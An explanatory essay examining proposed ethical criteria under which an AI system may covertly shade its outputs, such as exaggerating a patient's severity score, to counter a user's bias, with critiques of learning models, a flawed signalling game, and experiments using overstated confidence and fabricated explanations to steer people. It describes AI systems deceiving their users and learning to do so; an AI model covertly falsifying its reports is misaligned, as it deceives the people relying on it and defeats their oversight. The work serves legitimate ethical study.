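# When an AI system may covertly correct for human bias: five ethical criteria and their weaknesses

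## What covert correction is, and the five criteria

In covert compensation, an AI system adjusts its output to offset an expected bias in the person who will act on it, without telling that person. This can occur wherever software advises and a person decides, such as when a judge consults an estimate of the risk of reoffending, a recruiter works from a ranked list of applicants, or a child welfare worker looks at a risk score before deciding about a family. If the person deciding misjudges in a predictable direction, an accurate report may lead to a worse decision than a slightly inaccurate one. A developer who knows this could build a system that alters its reports so that the final decision comes out right.

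Swaminathan and Danks (2023), in *When Can My AI Lie?*, argued that a developer may have an AI system covertly correct for human bias under five conditions. Nandhini Swaminathan is a computer scientist and David Danks a philosopher, both then at the University of California San Diego. Swaminathan's master's thesis, *Bias Mitigation via Compensation in Multi-agent Systems* (2024), restated the conditions with small changes. The latest version is in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024), a short paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

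### The biased doctor

A clinical decision support system compares a patient's data with stored medical knowledge and recommends what to do. The doctor weighs the recommendation against his own judgement and decides. Swaminathan and Danks (2023) imagine a doctor with racial biases, some conscious and some not, who gives patients of one race less care than they need. His record shows this pattern, so the system overstates the symptoms of the next patient of that race. The doctor then orders the treatment the patient needs and never learns that the symptoms were overstated.

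Suppose, for example, that the system scores severity from 0 to 10 in whole points, and the doctor treats anyone he judges to be at 6 or above. He always judges patients from one group to be 2 points below the score on the screen. If the system reports a true score of 7 for a patient from that group, he judges the patient to be at 5 and sends them home untreated. If the system reports 9 instead, he judges the patient to be at 7 and treats them.

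The misreading changes the decision only for patients at 6 and 7, who need the treatment but don't get it. The doctor reads a patient at 8 as a 6 and still treats her, and reads a patient at 5 as a 3 and rightly doesn't. Adding 2 points to every score in the group corrects the decisions for patients at 6 and 7 without changing the others. A patient at 5, for example, is reported as a 7, which the doctor reads as a 5, so she still goes untreated. Scores near the top of the scale can't rise by the full 2 points, but the doctor reads a reported 10 as an 8, which is still high enough for treatment. The correction depends on the size of the bias being estimated correctly. If the doctor in fact reads these patients accurately, adding 2 points will lead to treatment for patients at 4 and 5, who don't need it.

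By 2024 the example had changed. The doctor now wants to perform novel and interesting surgeries, and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. The system reports such patients as less sick, which it can learn to do from experience without being programmed to. This correction runs in the opposite direction from the earlier one but has the same structure.

The *user* is the person who receives the output and makes the decision, here the doctor. The *affected person* is the one whose interests the decision affects, here the patient. Swaminathan calls this person the "target", which can mislead because the doctor is the one being deceived. In the 2024 paper, the affected people are "individuals *I*". The *external goal*, G, is the measure of success for the human and system together, such as correct diagnosis or, in the numerical example, treatment for everyone at a true 6 or above. The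 *personal goal*, H, is what the user actually pursues when it differs from G.

H fits the surgeon better than it fits the doctor of 2023, because the surgeon wants something besides accurate diagnosis. A doctor with an unconscious bias may sincerely want to treat everyone at 6 or above but misread some patients. He then has no rival goal that he would acknowledge, so H can only mean the goal his behaviour happens to serve. Another doctor may read every patient correctly but treat members of one group only from 8 upwards because he cares less about them. His decisions are identical to those of a doctor who reads that group 2 points too low. A bias, meaning a systematic departure from what G requires, may therefore be an error or a different value, and a list of past decisions will not always show which.

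### Neighbouring practices

A developer who knows about the doctor's bias could also act openly. The screen would show 7, perhaps with a note that the doctor has undertreated patients like this one. Swaminathan uses "intervention" for systems that give users feedback and suggestions as they decide. She argues that users often ignore such advice because of their biases. With what she calls "inference", the system adjusts the result after the user has decided. For example, if a recruiter keeps ranking one group of applicants low, the system moves them up in the final list. This bypasses the recruiter and does little to make him a better judge of applicants.

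Compensation is supposed to avoid both problems. It provokes no resistance, and on her account it also improves the human decision-maker in the long run. The second claim is hard to accept when the compensation is covert. If a doctor sees a 9, thinks "more like a 7", and the patient he treats turns out to have been a 7, his habit of discounting has been confirmed.

A *nudge* is a change in how someone's choices appear. Under Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, it must not forbid any option or significantly change economic incentives. An order form with the treatment already ticked would be a nudge, because the doctor could still see the 7 and untick the box. Most nudges leave the facts alone, but some create an illusion. A standard example is painting lane lines closer together on a sharp turn, which makes drivers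 feel they are going faster than they are. Covert compensation is more like the painted lines than like a cafeteria with the healthy food at eye level. But Thaler and Sunstein have in mind ends that people already hold, such as the driver's presumable wish to get round the bend safely, whereas the developer steers the doctor towards G whether he holds it or not.

Whether the reported 9 is a lie under the traditional definition depends on the developer's intention. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives that definition: someone lies when they make a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. People can lie to one another through machines, so the developer who wrote the rule "add 2" could be the liar even though only the software addresses the doctor. But the developer wants the doctor to end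 up believing that the patient is at 7, which is true, rather than at 9. The encyclopedia calls this kind of untruth, told to a distrustful hearer so that he will arrive at a truth, an "altruistic lie", and notes that it does not count as a lie under the traditional definition.

It is still deception, because the doctor comes away falsely believing that 9 was the system's honest estimate. A close parallel in the encyclopedia is a crime boss who tells a suspected informant that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss doesn't expect the man to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does, so he is trying to deceive without lying. The other doctor reads scores correctly but requires higher scores from one group, so the plan works only if he takes the 9 at face value. In that case, the statement is an ordinary lie that meets all four conditions. Covert compensation therefore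 involves deception in both cases, but whether it also involves lying depends on how the user's bias works.

A system can also mislead without false numbers. It could put the alarming findings at the top of the page and leave out the reassuring ones, and every line would be true. Philosophers call the spoken version paltering. For example, a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. "Deception" should therefore mean causing someone to hold a false belief, whether by false statements or by selective or distorted true ones. Swaminathan uses a narrower working definition, on which an AI system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in order to make the human-AI system more likely to succeed. That describes the cases she wants to defend, but it includes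 the good purpose in the definition, so a shopping assistant that misled customers purely for the seller's profit might not count as deceptive. It is safer to leave the purpose out of the definition and argue about it separately.

Compensation can also occur without deception. If the doctor knew that the system adjusts some scores to offset the habits of the person reading them, the system would still be compensating but would conceal much less. Swaminathan and Danks therefore say that compensation *may* rise to the level of deception.

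The remaining charge is paternalism, meaning that the developer imposes his own judgement on a competent adult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because it believes this will be good for that person. The shaded score interferes with the doctor's autonomy (the encyclopedia counts lying among the clear cases), and he has not consented to it. But the developer shades the score to benefit the patient, not the doctor, which is why Swaminathan and Danks held from the start that the framework of paternalism "does not straightforwardly apply".

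Restricting one person to protect another is sometimes paternalist, but not in the case of the undertreated patient. The encyclopedia classes a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, as "impure" paternalism. The ban is paternalist because the smokers, if they have the relevant information, consent to the harm. A rule against polluting the air also restricts manufacturers, but it just prevents harm to others, because the people who breathe the air have not consented. The same is true of the undertreated patient. He would be like the smoker only if he knew about the treatment and preferred to go without it.

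A system that covertly corrects someone's self-harming choices for that person's own sake is paternalist, as Swaminathan and Danks accept. In her thesis, Swaminathan calls compensation a form of paternalism in one chapter, but in the next she calls her framework "fundamentally non-paternalistic". The second description is correct for the biased doctor, under the encyclopedia's conditions for paternalism. However, although preventing harm to others is usually a better reason to interfere with someone than his own good is, a good reason to interfere is not enough to make deceit a fair way of doing it.

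### The five criteria

Swaminathan and Danks, following biomedical ethics, treat honesty as a real duty that weightier considerations can override. The criteria say when that happens. In the 2024 wording, a developer may introduce compensation, even undisclosed, when all of these hold:

1. There is "good evidence" that the user's specific values harm the affected people, who lose something of value when the decision follows H instead of G.
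2. There is a justified belief that "a reasonable *I*", that is, a reasonable affected person, would consent to the compensation if aware of it in advance.
3. G has "significantly more moral weight than *H*", and there is a realistic prospect of achieving it.
4. The system compensates no more than it must in order to achieve G.
5. The system "actively minimizes the negative effects of the compensatory act".

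In the numerical example, the developer would need evidence that this doctor reads these patients 2 points low, and reason to think that a reasonable patient at 7 would want the score raised. The developer would have to believe that getting sick people treated matters much more than whatever the doctor gets from deciding as he does. He would also have to justify showing a 9, since an 8 would already get the patient at 7 treated. Finally, he would have to look for harm the false score might do elsewhere, for instance to the next doctor who opens the file.

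The second criterion concerns the consent of the affected person, who in the doctor's case is the patient. None of the five criteria requires the developer to ask whether the doctor, the only person deceived, would agree.

In addition to the five criteria, Swaminathan and Danks hold that one ought not to deceive or compensate if there is another way to reach the moral goal. On their view, even a developer who meets all five criteria should not use covert correction when an honest remedy is available. They think, however, that other ways of reducing bias have proven ineffective in many domains.

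The list changed in several important ways between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 version called the conditions "both necessary and sufficient", so a developer who failed any one of them would be acting wrongly. The 2024 version claimed only that they are sufficient and allowed that compensation might be permissible in other circumstances. The weaker claim seems right, because a doctor who knows his own weakness and asks for hidden corrections has arguably permitted them, even if the evidence that he harms anyone is still limited.

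The claim that the five conditions are sufficient is still a strong one, because a single convincing case in which all five hold and the deception is nevertheless wrong would refute it. In the thesis, Swaminathan more cautiously presents the conditions as a checklist for an "ethically sensitive developer", who must still use judgement. Such a case might not refute this weaker claim.

The consent condition also changed. In 2023 the developer had to believe that the actual target, with their own fears and preferences, would consent. In both 2024 texts, the condition is whether a *reasonable* target would. A patient might dislike the thought of software managing his doctor so much that he would rather risk going untreated. His likely refusal stops the correction under the 2023 wording, but may not under the later wording if a reasonable patient would have agreed. The newer test is far easier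 to apply to thousands of patients whom the developer will never meet, but it gives each of them less of a say.

The comparison of moral weight is new in the 2024 paper. The earlier condition, which the thesis keeps, required only that the moral objective have a realistic prospect of achievement. This omission perhaps mattered little in the case of a racially biased doctor, because hardly anyone would give racial prejudice moral weight of its own. But Swaminathan and Danks now write of the user's "specific values" instead of biases, and their main example is a surgeon who likes unusual cases. That kind of professional interest has some claim to respect, so it has to be weighed against the patient's health. This is probably why they added the comparison, though they do not explain the change.

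They also replaced the word "deception" with "compensation" throughout the list. The older wording required the developer to use as little *deception* as necessary, which gave him a reason to tell users whatever he could. The newer wording requires only that he use as little *compensation* as necessary, so a small adjustment can qualify even if it is kept wholly secret. Only the last-resort condition in the surrounding text still gives him a reason to be open.

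The criteria permit the "algorithm designer/developer" to correct for bias covertly. Swaminathan defines this as the individual or team responsible for creating, maintaining and refining the algorithm. The criteria don't cover what the hospital that buys the system is entitled to know. They are also not meant to let software decide on its own which doctors need correcting, although the thesis comes close to allowing this, because its system works out whether the patient would consent and checks whether it could defend its output before a professional association or a court of law. Nor do the criteria establish when a developer would be obliged to correct for bias. In 2023, Swaminathan and Danks left that question for later work.

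## How an AI system comes to correct a person covertly

A developer can write a covert correction by hand, like the rule that adds 2 points to the scores of one group of patients. A system can also learn such a rule without instruction, if its training rewards it for the decisions people make after reading its output. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *Bias Mitigation via Compensation*, argue that this is the natural and even inevitable result when an AI system keeps learning alongside a biased person. If they are right, the five criteria will be hard to apply in practice, because a developer whose system learns to add 2 points on its own may not know there is a correction to check.

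Swaminathan and Danks support the claim with a theorem, a small model of the doctor, a simulation and a game. The theorem is correct but proves less than they say, and the game contains a mistake that invalidates its result.

### Learning from the user's decisions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. In each situation, called a state, it takes one of the available actions and receives a number, called the reward. Over many trials, it shifts towards the actions that have produced the most reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and the best policy is the one that produces the most reward in the long run.

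Suppose the system that scores patients from 0 to 10 earns 1 point when the doctor makes the right decision and 0 when he makes the wrong one. If the doctor reads scores accurately, reporting a true 7 as a 7 earns the point. But if he reads one group's scores as 2 points lower than reported, he sends that patient home and the system earns nothing, whereas a report of 8 or more would earn the point. After enough patients, the system will report higher scores for that group. It can learn to do this without being told about race or the doctor's threshold, as long as it can tell the groups apart and learn which reports led to the right decision.

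Swaminathan and Danks put this in general form. Let R(e, o, a) be the reward when the environment is in state e, the other agents do o, and the system takes action a. Let π* be the best policy when the other agents behave optimally. Now suppose they do something worse, o′, so that the system's usual action earns less than before: R(e, o′, a) < R(e, o, a). Suppose also that another action, a′, would now earn more than a: R(e, o′, a) < R(e, o′, a′). Then π* is no longer the best policy. The proof needs only two sentences, since the assumption that a′ earns more already contains most of the conclusion.

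Whether a system learns to correct a doctor depends on what its developer rewards. If a system learns to predict severity from medical records and its developer then freezes it, it receives no data on the doctor's decisions and has nothing to compensate for. Swaminathan describes traditional clinical decision support roughly this way. To learn the correction, a system also needs feedback on which decisions were right. That feedback may be hard to get for the patients who matter here, because a hospital that sends a sick patient home may never learn of its mistake.

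The theorem also assumes that cases arrive independently, so that what the system does with one patient doesn't affect the next. This assumption fails if a doctor notices that scores for one group run high and starts to discount them further. The system could then raise those scores again, leading the doctor to discount them even more.

The theorem does not require a′ to be deceptive. It could be a note on the screen telling the doctor that he has sent similar patients home before. If the note changes his decision, the system receives the same reward as it would for a false 9. The theorem therefore shows that a system which learns from outcomes will adapt to a biased user, but not that it will deceive him.

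### The one-step doctor model

Swaminathan and Danks built a very small version of the doctor's case to show deception in particular. The system acts once per patient, collects its reward and stops. It knows in advance whether the doctor's planned treatment is too aggressive, correct or not aggressive enough, and the worked example covers only treatment that is not aggressive enough. The system can understate the patient's condition, leave it alone or exaggerate it. It gets 0 points if it doesn't interfere. If it does, it earns 2 points when the patient gets the proper treatment and loses 1 when the treatment is insufficient.

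A single number, θ, controls what the system does. It exaggerates with probability σ = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which climbs from 0 towards 1 as θ increases, and it divides the remaining probability equally between understating and leaving things alone. Its average reward is therefore

2σ − (1 − σ)/2 = (5σ − 1)/2.

The average reward rises with σ, and σ rises with θ. Policy gradient, the training method, moves θ a small step in the direction that increases the average reward. Here that always means increasing θ, so the probability of exaggerating approaches 1. A system that starts at θ = 0 exaggerates half the time at first. If each step equals the full slope of the reward curve, the first update raises that rate to about 65 per cent and the second to about 77 per cent.

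In their published calculation, Swaminathan and Danks list the reward for not interfering as 0 but compute the slope as though it were −1. Swaminathan's thesis uses 0 in the formula. The system learns to exaggerate with either value, but if exaggeration sometimes fails, the value affects whether exaggerating is better than not interfering. Suppose exaggeration gets the patient treated with probability q, earning 2 points, and otherwise loses 1 point. Its average reward is then 3q − 1, which exceeds 0 only if exaggeration works more than a third of the time, but exceeds −1 if it has any chance of working.

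Swaminathan and Danks made the reward larger than the penalty so that the system would not end up leaving the doctor alone. That aim is hard to reconcile with their own criterion of minimal intervention.

The bigger limitation is that exaggerating is the only available action that can earn the system 2 points. Suppose the developer adds an open warning, which the doctor heeds with probability h and otherwise ignores. A heeded warning earns 2 points and an ignored one loses 1, so the average is 2h − (1 − h) = 3h − 1. If the doctor heeds 60 per cent of warnings, a warning earns 0.8 points on average, while exaggeration earns 2 because the model assumes it always works. If the doctor heeds every warning, both actions earn 2 points.

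So a system trained this way would come to deceive any doctor who sometimes ignores warnings, which fits the paper's claim that open advice often fails. But the developer can also change this by penalizing false reports. If the penalty is c points, exaggeration earns 2 − c, and the warning does better whenever h is greater than 1 − c/3. With a penalty of 1 point, openness is the better policy for a doctor who heeds more than two warnings in three. Whether a learning system ends up deceiving people therefore depends heavily on which actions its developer gives it and the size of the penalty for a falsehood.

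### A simulation with an anchored partner

The simulation leaves more to learning, because Swaminathan and Danks did not decide in advance which messages would earn points. Two programs, A and B, play a game. A has a private number and sends B either that number or a different one. B replies with a number. If A's private number and B's reply add up to 10, both earn 1 point. Otherwise both lose 1.

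Both programs use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each state. They choose at random at first, then increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate as the estimates improve.

In the control condition, both programs learn throughout the 5,000 rounds of a run. In the other condition, B stops learning after the first fifth of the run, while A continues. This imitates anchoring bias, the human tendency to rely too heavily on early information. Suppose that B ends up answering a 7 with a 4 and a 6 with a 3. When A's private number is 7, the pair needs a 3 from B, so A learns to send a 6, which is the same tactic as showing the doctor a 9.

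The pair succeeded in 97.18 per cent of rounds when B kept learning and in 77.66 per cent when B was anchored. Most of the loss came early, and the two conditions did not differ significantly in the last 1,000 rounds, so A had by then largely made up for B's rigidity. According to the thesis, A usually sent its true private number, though less often with the anchored partner (79.64 per cent of the time) than with the unbiased one (87.79 per cent).

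The odds of a match are about 7.2 to 1 (87.79 to 12.21) with the unbiased partner and about 3.9 to 1 (79.64 to 20.36) with the anchored partner, so the odds ratio is about 1.8. Swaminathan and Danks instead report an odds ratio of infinity from Fisher's exact test, which measures how unlikely a difference between two groups would be by chance. Their ratio makes this effect look far larger than the percentages support.

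An infinite ratio could arise only if one of the four counts were zero, for instance if A had never misreported to the unbiased partner. The reported p-value, about 2.21 × 10⁻⁵⁹, is what Fisher's test gives for two groups of 100 when one consists entirely of matches and the other entirely of mismatches. The test probably used some other tally, perhaps one that classed whole runs as truthful or not. The two statistics comparing success rates, an F value of 60.06 and a difference of 3.44 standard deviations, are consistent with each other if each condition had about ten runs, but the paper reports 10,000. The percentages are a better guide to what happened, and they show a moderate shift.

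It is also doubtful whether every mismatch is a deception. B begins with no idea what A's numbers mean and learns only which answers earn points. If A always sends a 3 when it holds a 7, and B learns to answer that 3 with a 3 of its own, the pair has settled on a code that scores every time, and A has misled nobody. As described, the rewards don't favour the truth over any other consistent code, and A's messages were false about 12 per cent of the time even with an unbiased partner. Unlike B, the doctor knows what a severity score is supposed to mean before the system shows him one, so a false score can deceive him.

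Swaminathan also cites systems that came to deceive without being designed to. A negotiating program at Meta feigned interest in items it did not value so that it could later concede them. In experiments by Floreano and colleagues, robots evolved false signals about the location of food when colonies were genetically mixed and selection favoured individual success, whereas genetically similar robots readily evolved cooperative signals.

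In both cases, the deceiver gained at the other party's expense. The examples therefore apply better to the doctor who deliberately holds one group to a higher standard, because that doctor's goal conflicts with the system's, than to the one who merely misreads some patients.

### The signalling game

An AI system can come to correct a person covertly through learning. Swaminathan and Danks also try to show that covert correction can be a stable arrangement between a system and a user who both act strategically. They use a signalling game, in which one party knows something and sends a signal, and the other responds to it.

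The system in the example is either honest or dishonest, and the user can't tell which. He starts out 60 per cent confident that it is honest. The system shows him either plain data or a recommendation, and he heeds it or ignores it. The payoffs were chosen by hand. Each cell below lists the system's payoff first and the user's second.

| System and signal | User heeds it | User ignores it |
|---|---|---|
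| Honest, plain data | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0 |
| Honest, recommendation | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Dishonest, plain data | 1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Dishonest, recommendation | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6 |

Oddly, both kinds of system get higher payoffs here when the user ignores their recommendation, although Swaminathan writes that she gave higher payoffs to desirable outcomes, such as users following recommendations.

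An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by switching alone and the user's beliefs match what the system does. Swaminathan and Danks look for one in which the honest and dishonest systems each sometimes show data and sometimes recommend. They report that the honest system recommends in 117 of 118 cases and the dishonest one in 44 of 59. They conclude from this that both take an active role in helping the user.

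That equilibrium does not exist. A system will mix its signals only if both pay the same. Let x be the probability that the user heeds plain data, and y the probability that he heeds a recommendation. The honest system is indifferent when

0.5 + 1.5x = 0.7 − 0.1y,

and the dishonest one when

0.2 + 0.8x = 0.7 − 0.3y.

Solving these together gives x = 1/37 and y = 59/37. The paper reports both values, but 59/37 is about 1.59, and no probability can exceed 1.

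The conflict is also visible without solving anything. A recommendation never earns the honest system more than 0.7, so for that system to be indifferent the user must heed plain data no more than about 13 per cent of the time. A recommendation always earns the dishonest system at least 0.4, so for that system he must heed plain data at least 25 per cent of the time. He can't do both. (The reported frequencies contain a smaller slip as well. The authors' own equations give the honest system a 1 in 117 chance of showing data, not 1 in 118, and the dishonest one 10 in 39, not 15 in 59.)

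In one of the game's equilibria, both kinds of system show the user plain data and he follows it. Because both act alike, he can't tell which kind he faces and still believes there is a 60 per cent chance that it is honest. On average, he gets 1.32 by following the data and 0.16 by ignoring it. The honest system gets 2 and the dishonest one gets 1, and neither could get more than 0.7 by making a recommendation instead.

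In the other, both kinds of system recommend and the user ignores them. At 60 per cent confidence, he gets 0.36 from ignoring a recommendation and 0.34 from following it. Both systems get 0.7. Neither has a reason to switch to plain data, because he would ignore that too. Ignoring it makes sense for him only if he would take plain data as a sign of dishonesty and put the chance of an honest system at no more than 1 in 21.

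Such suspicion is hard to justify, because if plain data surprised the person, he would have more reason to think the system honest than dishonest. An honest system would gain from switching to plain data if he heeded it more than 2 times in 15, but a dishonest one would gain only if he heeded it more than 5 times in 8.

The remaining combinations of strategies produce no other outcome, so the user learns nothing from the signal in any equilibrium. The example therefore also refutes the general proposition it was meant to illustrate, that an equilibrium with partly revealing signals exists whenever the two sides sometimes prefer different responses. Their preferences do sometimes differ here, because a dishonest system that shows plain data benefits when the user heeds the data, while the user would be better off ignoring it.

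Even with corrected payoffs, the game would not be a good model of the biased doctor, because the user in the game has no bias. He weighs the evidence properly and chooses the option with the highest payoff for him. The hidden fact is whether the system is honest, not the patient's condition, so neither signal corresponds to showing the doctor a 9 instead of a 7.

Covert correction also conflicts with equilibrium in a deeper way, because in equilibrium the user knows the system's strategy. If a doctor deliberately held one group to a higher standard and knew that the system added 2 points for that group, the doctor would subtract them again.

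### Experiments with people

Experiments can test whether people respond to shaded advice as the theory assumes. Those described here date from 2022 to 2024 and gave advice as a confidence level or a list of contributing factors, whereas a present-day language model might offer several paragraphs of argument. In the studies that adjusted advice to steer people, the researchers did the shading themselves. They collected data on how people use advice, fitted a model to it, and searched for the output that would lead people to a chosen answer.

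Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether overstating an AI system's confidence would make people more accurate. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed, by moving a pointer along a scale. They moved it further towards an answer to show more confidence in it. They then saw the system's advice on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The four tasks were dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing a person's income from census details. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people.

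The 49 to 79 first-round participants in each task changed their response only about half the time. They probably should have changed it more often, because on their own they were right in 64 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the task, while the advice was right in 78 to 90 per cent. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model when people respond to advice and how much they change their response. They then looked for the adjustment to the displayed confidence that would most improve the final answers. The adjustment raised the displayed confidence without changing which answer the system recommended.

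The researchers then recruited 50 new participants for each task and randomly assigned them to see either the true or the overstated confidence. Participants who saw the overstated confidence improved their accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up in Britain, again with 50 people per task, their final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities, or 5.2 points overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British results.

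This covert correction worked on real people, but it addressed a different kind of bias from the doctor's. The participants relied too little on advice that was better than their own judgement. Everyone received the same adjustment, which pushed those who already relied too much on the advice to rely on it even more. Participants also received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the system was less reliable than it looked. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the adjustment as a possible nudge but accept that "the AI can mislead the user", and they don't recommend the method for practical use. They did not test experts such as doctors, or how people adapt over time.

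Overstated confidence can also do harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to recognise cities from photographs with help from an AI system. The system was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but it displayed an average confidence of 60, 70 or 80 per cent to three groups of 42. When the displayed confidence was accurate, the advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. When it was too high, the gain was only 7.2 points, because people accepted more of the system's wrong answers. Only 26 per cent of those who worked with the overconfident system noticed that it was overconfident.

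The two results are compatible because pushing people towards advice helps when the advice is much better than their own judgement, and helps less as that advantage shrinks. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, overstated confidence added 3.1 points to final accuracy when the advice was right 85 per cent of the time, but only 0.7 points at 75 per cent. The system in the later experiment was less accurate still, and nobody had fitted its overconfidence to how people used its advice. A developer who knows only that users tend to undervalue a system's advice therefore can't tell whether overstating the system's confidence will help.

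In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system's confidence ran too high or too low and gave them feedback on practice questions. Now 74 per cent of those with the overconfident system recognised the fault. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their final accuracy did not significantly improve. This gives some support to the worry that honest remedies can fail. However, participants were warned about a fault in the system. A warning about the doctor's own record might have a different effect, since it gives him no reason to think that the score is wrong.

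A system can also steer people by changing only its explanation, leaving its recommendation and confidence as they were. Li and Yin (2024) tested this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants judged a person's income, a defendant's risk of reoffending, or whether a text was biased or toxic. Alongside the system's recommendation, they saw how much each factor, such as age or a particular word, had supposedly contributed to it. Standard methods called LIME and SHAP estimate these contributions from the system itself. Li and Yin instead produced them without reference to the system's reasons, starting from random numbers and adjusting them until their model of human behaviour predicted the decision they wanted. The only restriction was that the numbers had to add up in favour of the recommendation.

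The researchers first used the method to do harm. The explanations pushed participants to judge, for example, that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In each task, 65 to 92 people saw these explanations, and others saw the standard ones. Participants' errors became significantly more unequal between groups in the income, reoffending and textual bias tasks, but the change was only marginally significant in the toxicity task.

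Li and Yin then used the same method to help people, changing only the target decisions. The new targets came from a separate procedure that combined independent human judgements with the system's and generally did better than either alone. Each task had between 46 and 84 participants. Their accuracy rose significantly for income, reoffending and textual bias, but did not change significantly for toxicity, where they were already right more than 80 per cent of the time. The method required no access to the AI model, so someone other than the model's developer could use it, given enough records of how people had responded to the model's advice.

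Participants rated both the harmful and the helpful explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, with no significant differences. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is indirect because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and rated it without being asked whether anyone had tampered with it.

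## Evidence that the user's bias harms someone

In the experiments on shaded advice, the researchers could tell when people were wrong because they knew the right answers, such as which city each photograph showed. A developer who wants to correct a doctor rarely knows the right answers. But the first criterion requires "good evidence" that the doctor's values deprived patients of something they would have had if he had pursued G.

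To meet this criterion, the developer needs to show that the doctor departs from G in a consistent direction, since a system can't offset random departures. The departures must harm people whom the developer can identify, at least by type. In the numerical example, these are the patients at 6 and 7. The system must also judge these cases better than the doctor. Swaminathan and Danks don't list this as a separate requirement, but without it the correction would turn good decisions into bad ones.

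In her thesis, Swaminathan asks for "cogent proof" that the doctor's actions "might harm" a patient. The developer would build this proof from the doctor's history and the documents of earlier patients. Her criterion combines a high standard of proof with a very low standard of harm, because almost any doctor's actions might harm someone. Her model of the doctor gives no further guidance, since it assumes that his biases always make him undertreat.

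One of her examples shows how easily a developer could mistake sound judgement for bias. A system detects that a doctor often dismisses rare conditions in favour of common ones, so it exaggerates symptoms in the patient's record to make the doctor test for the rare ones. Suppose 200 patients have a common illness and 1 has a rare one. A certain symptom appears in a tenth of those with the common illness, in the one patient with the rare illness, and in nobody else. If a doctor always diagnoses the common illness in the 21 patients with the symptom, he will be right about 20 of them.

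Testing all 21 patients may still be worthwhile if the rare illness is deadly and the test is cheap. That depends on how bad a missed case is compared with 20 needless tests, and the doctor could disagree about that even with the odds exactly right.

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) defines a cognitive bias as "a systematic pattern of deviation from rationality". Researchers have identified about 200, including ignoring how common a condition is, which is the opposite of this doctor's habit. The paper adds that mental shortcuts sometimes work as well as complex decision rules. A shortcut therefore counts against a doctor only if it leads to worse decisions. Doctors can also depart from G without being irrational, as when a surgeon reasons perfectly but wants interesting operations.

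### Error, value or private information

Suppose the developer finds that the doctor keeps sending home patients from one group who score 6 or 7. The doctor may be misreading them or deliberately requiring an 8, but he may also have information that the system lacks. Perhaps a clinic has already started treating many of these patients, which he learns by asking them because the record omits it. In that case, a score of 7 overstates their need, and he is right to send them home.

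The economist Ashesh Rambachan draws the same distinctions in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022). A judge's or doctor's choices may differ from a model's because the person predicts badly, wants something different, or has information that the model lacks.

The first criterion depends most on whether the doctor has information the system lacks. A sick patient goes without treatment whether the doctor misreads patients or cares less about them. But if the doctor knows better than the system, there is no harm unless the system interferes.

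The difference between an error and a value matters more when the developer chooses a remedy. A doctor who misreads some patients might change his decisions if the screen showed him his record, but one who deliberately requires an 8 from one group probably wouldn't. Since Swaminathan and Danks permit deception only when nothing else will work, the developer needs some idea of which kind of doctor is using the system.

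Their change of example makes this evidence harder to get. The racially biased doctor could have been making errors, acting on his values, or both. The surgeon is meant to illustrate differing values, as is a more troubling doctor in the 2024 paper who prioritizes the health of one sex. The developer therefore has to infer someone's values from his decisions. But a surgeon who operates more often than his colleagues may be receiving the patients they find too difficult.

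Swaminathan and Danks say that inference to a person's goals or values is "almost always partial and noisy". They use this to argue that a system that tries to adopt the user's goals will get them slightly wrong and continue to compensate. But the same limitation also weakens the developer's evidence about what those goals are.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate errors from values

More data on the doctor's decisions would not be enough to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour leaves their values open. They describe a person by two things. The reward function, R, gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.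 The resulting behaviour is the policy, π, so that

p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

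Four accounts correctly predict every decision of the doctor who treats one group only at 8 or above. He may be misreading that group, or he may want exactly what he does. He may have no preferences and act from fixed habit. Or he may want the opposite of what he does and always choose the worst action by his own standards.

The last two explanations are absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and the absurd ones are very simple by this measure. Once a program reproduces the doctor's behaviour, adding that he values behaving in exactly this way, or that he values nothing, takes very little extra code. Reversing both his values and his planner also takes almost no extra code, so every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

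A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it occurs. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but present it as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which any favoured explanation is short.

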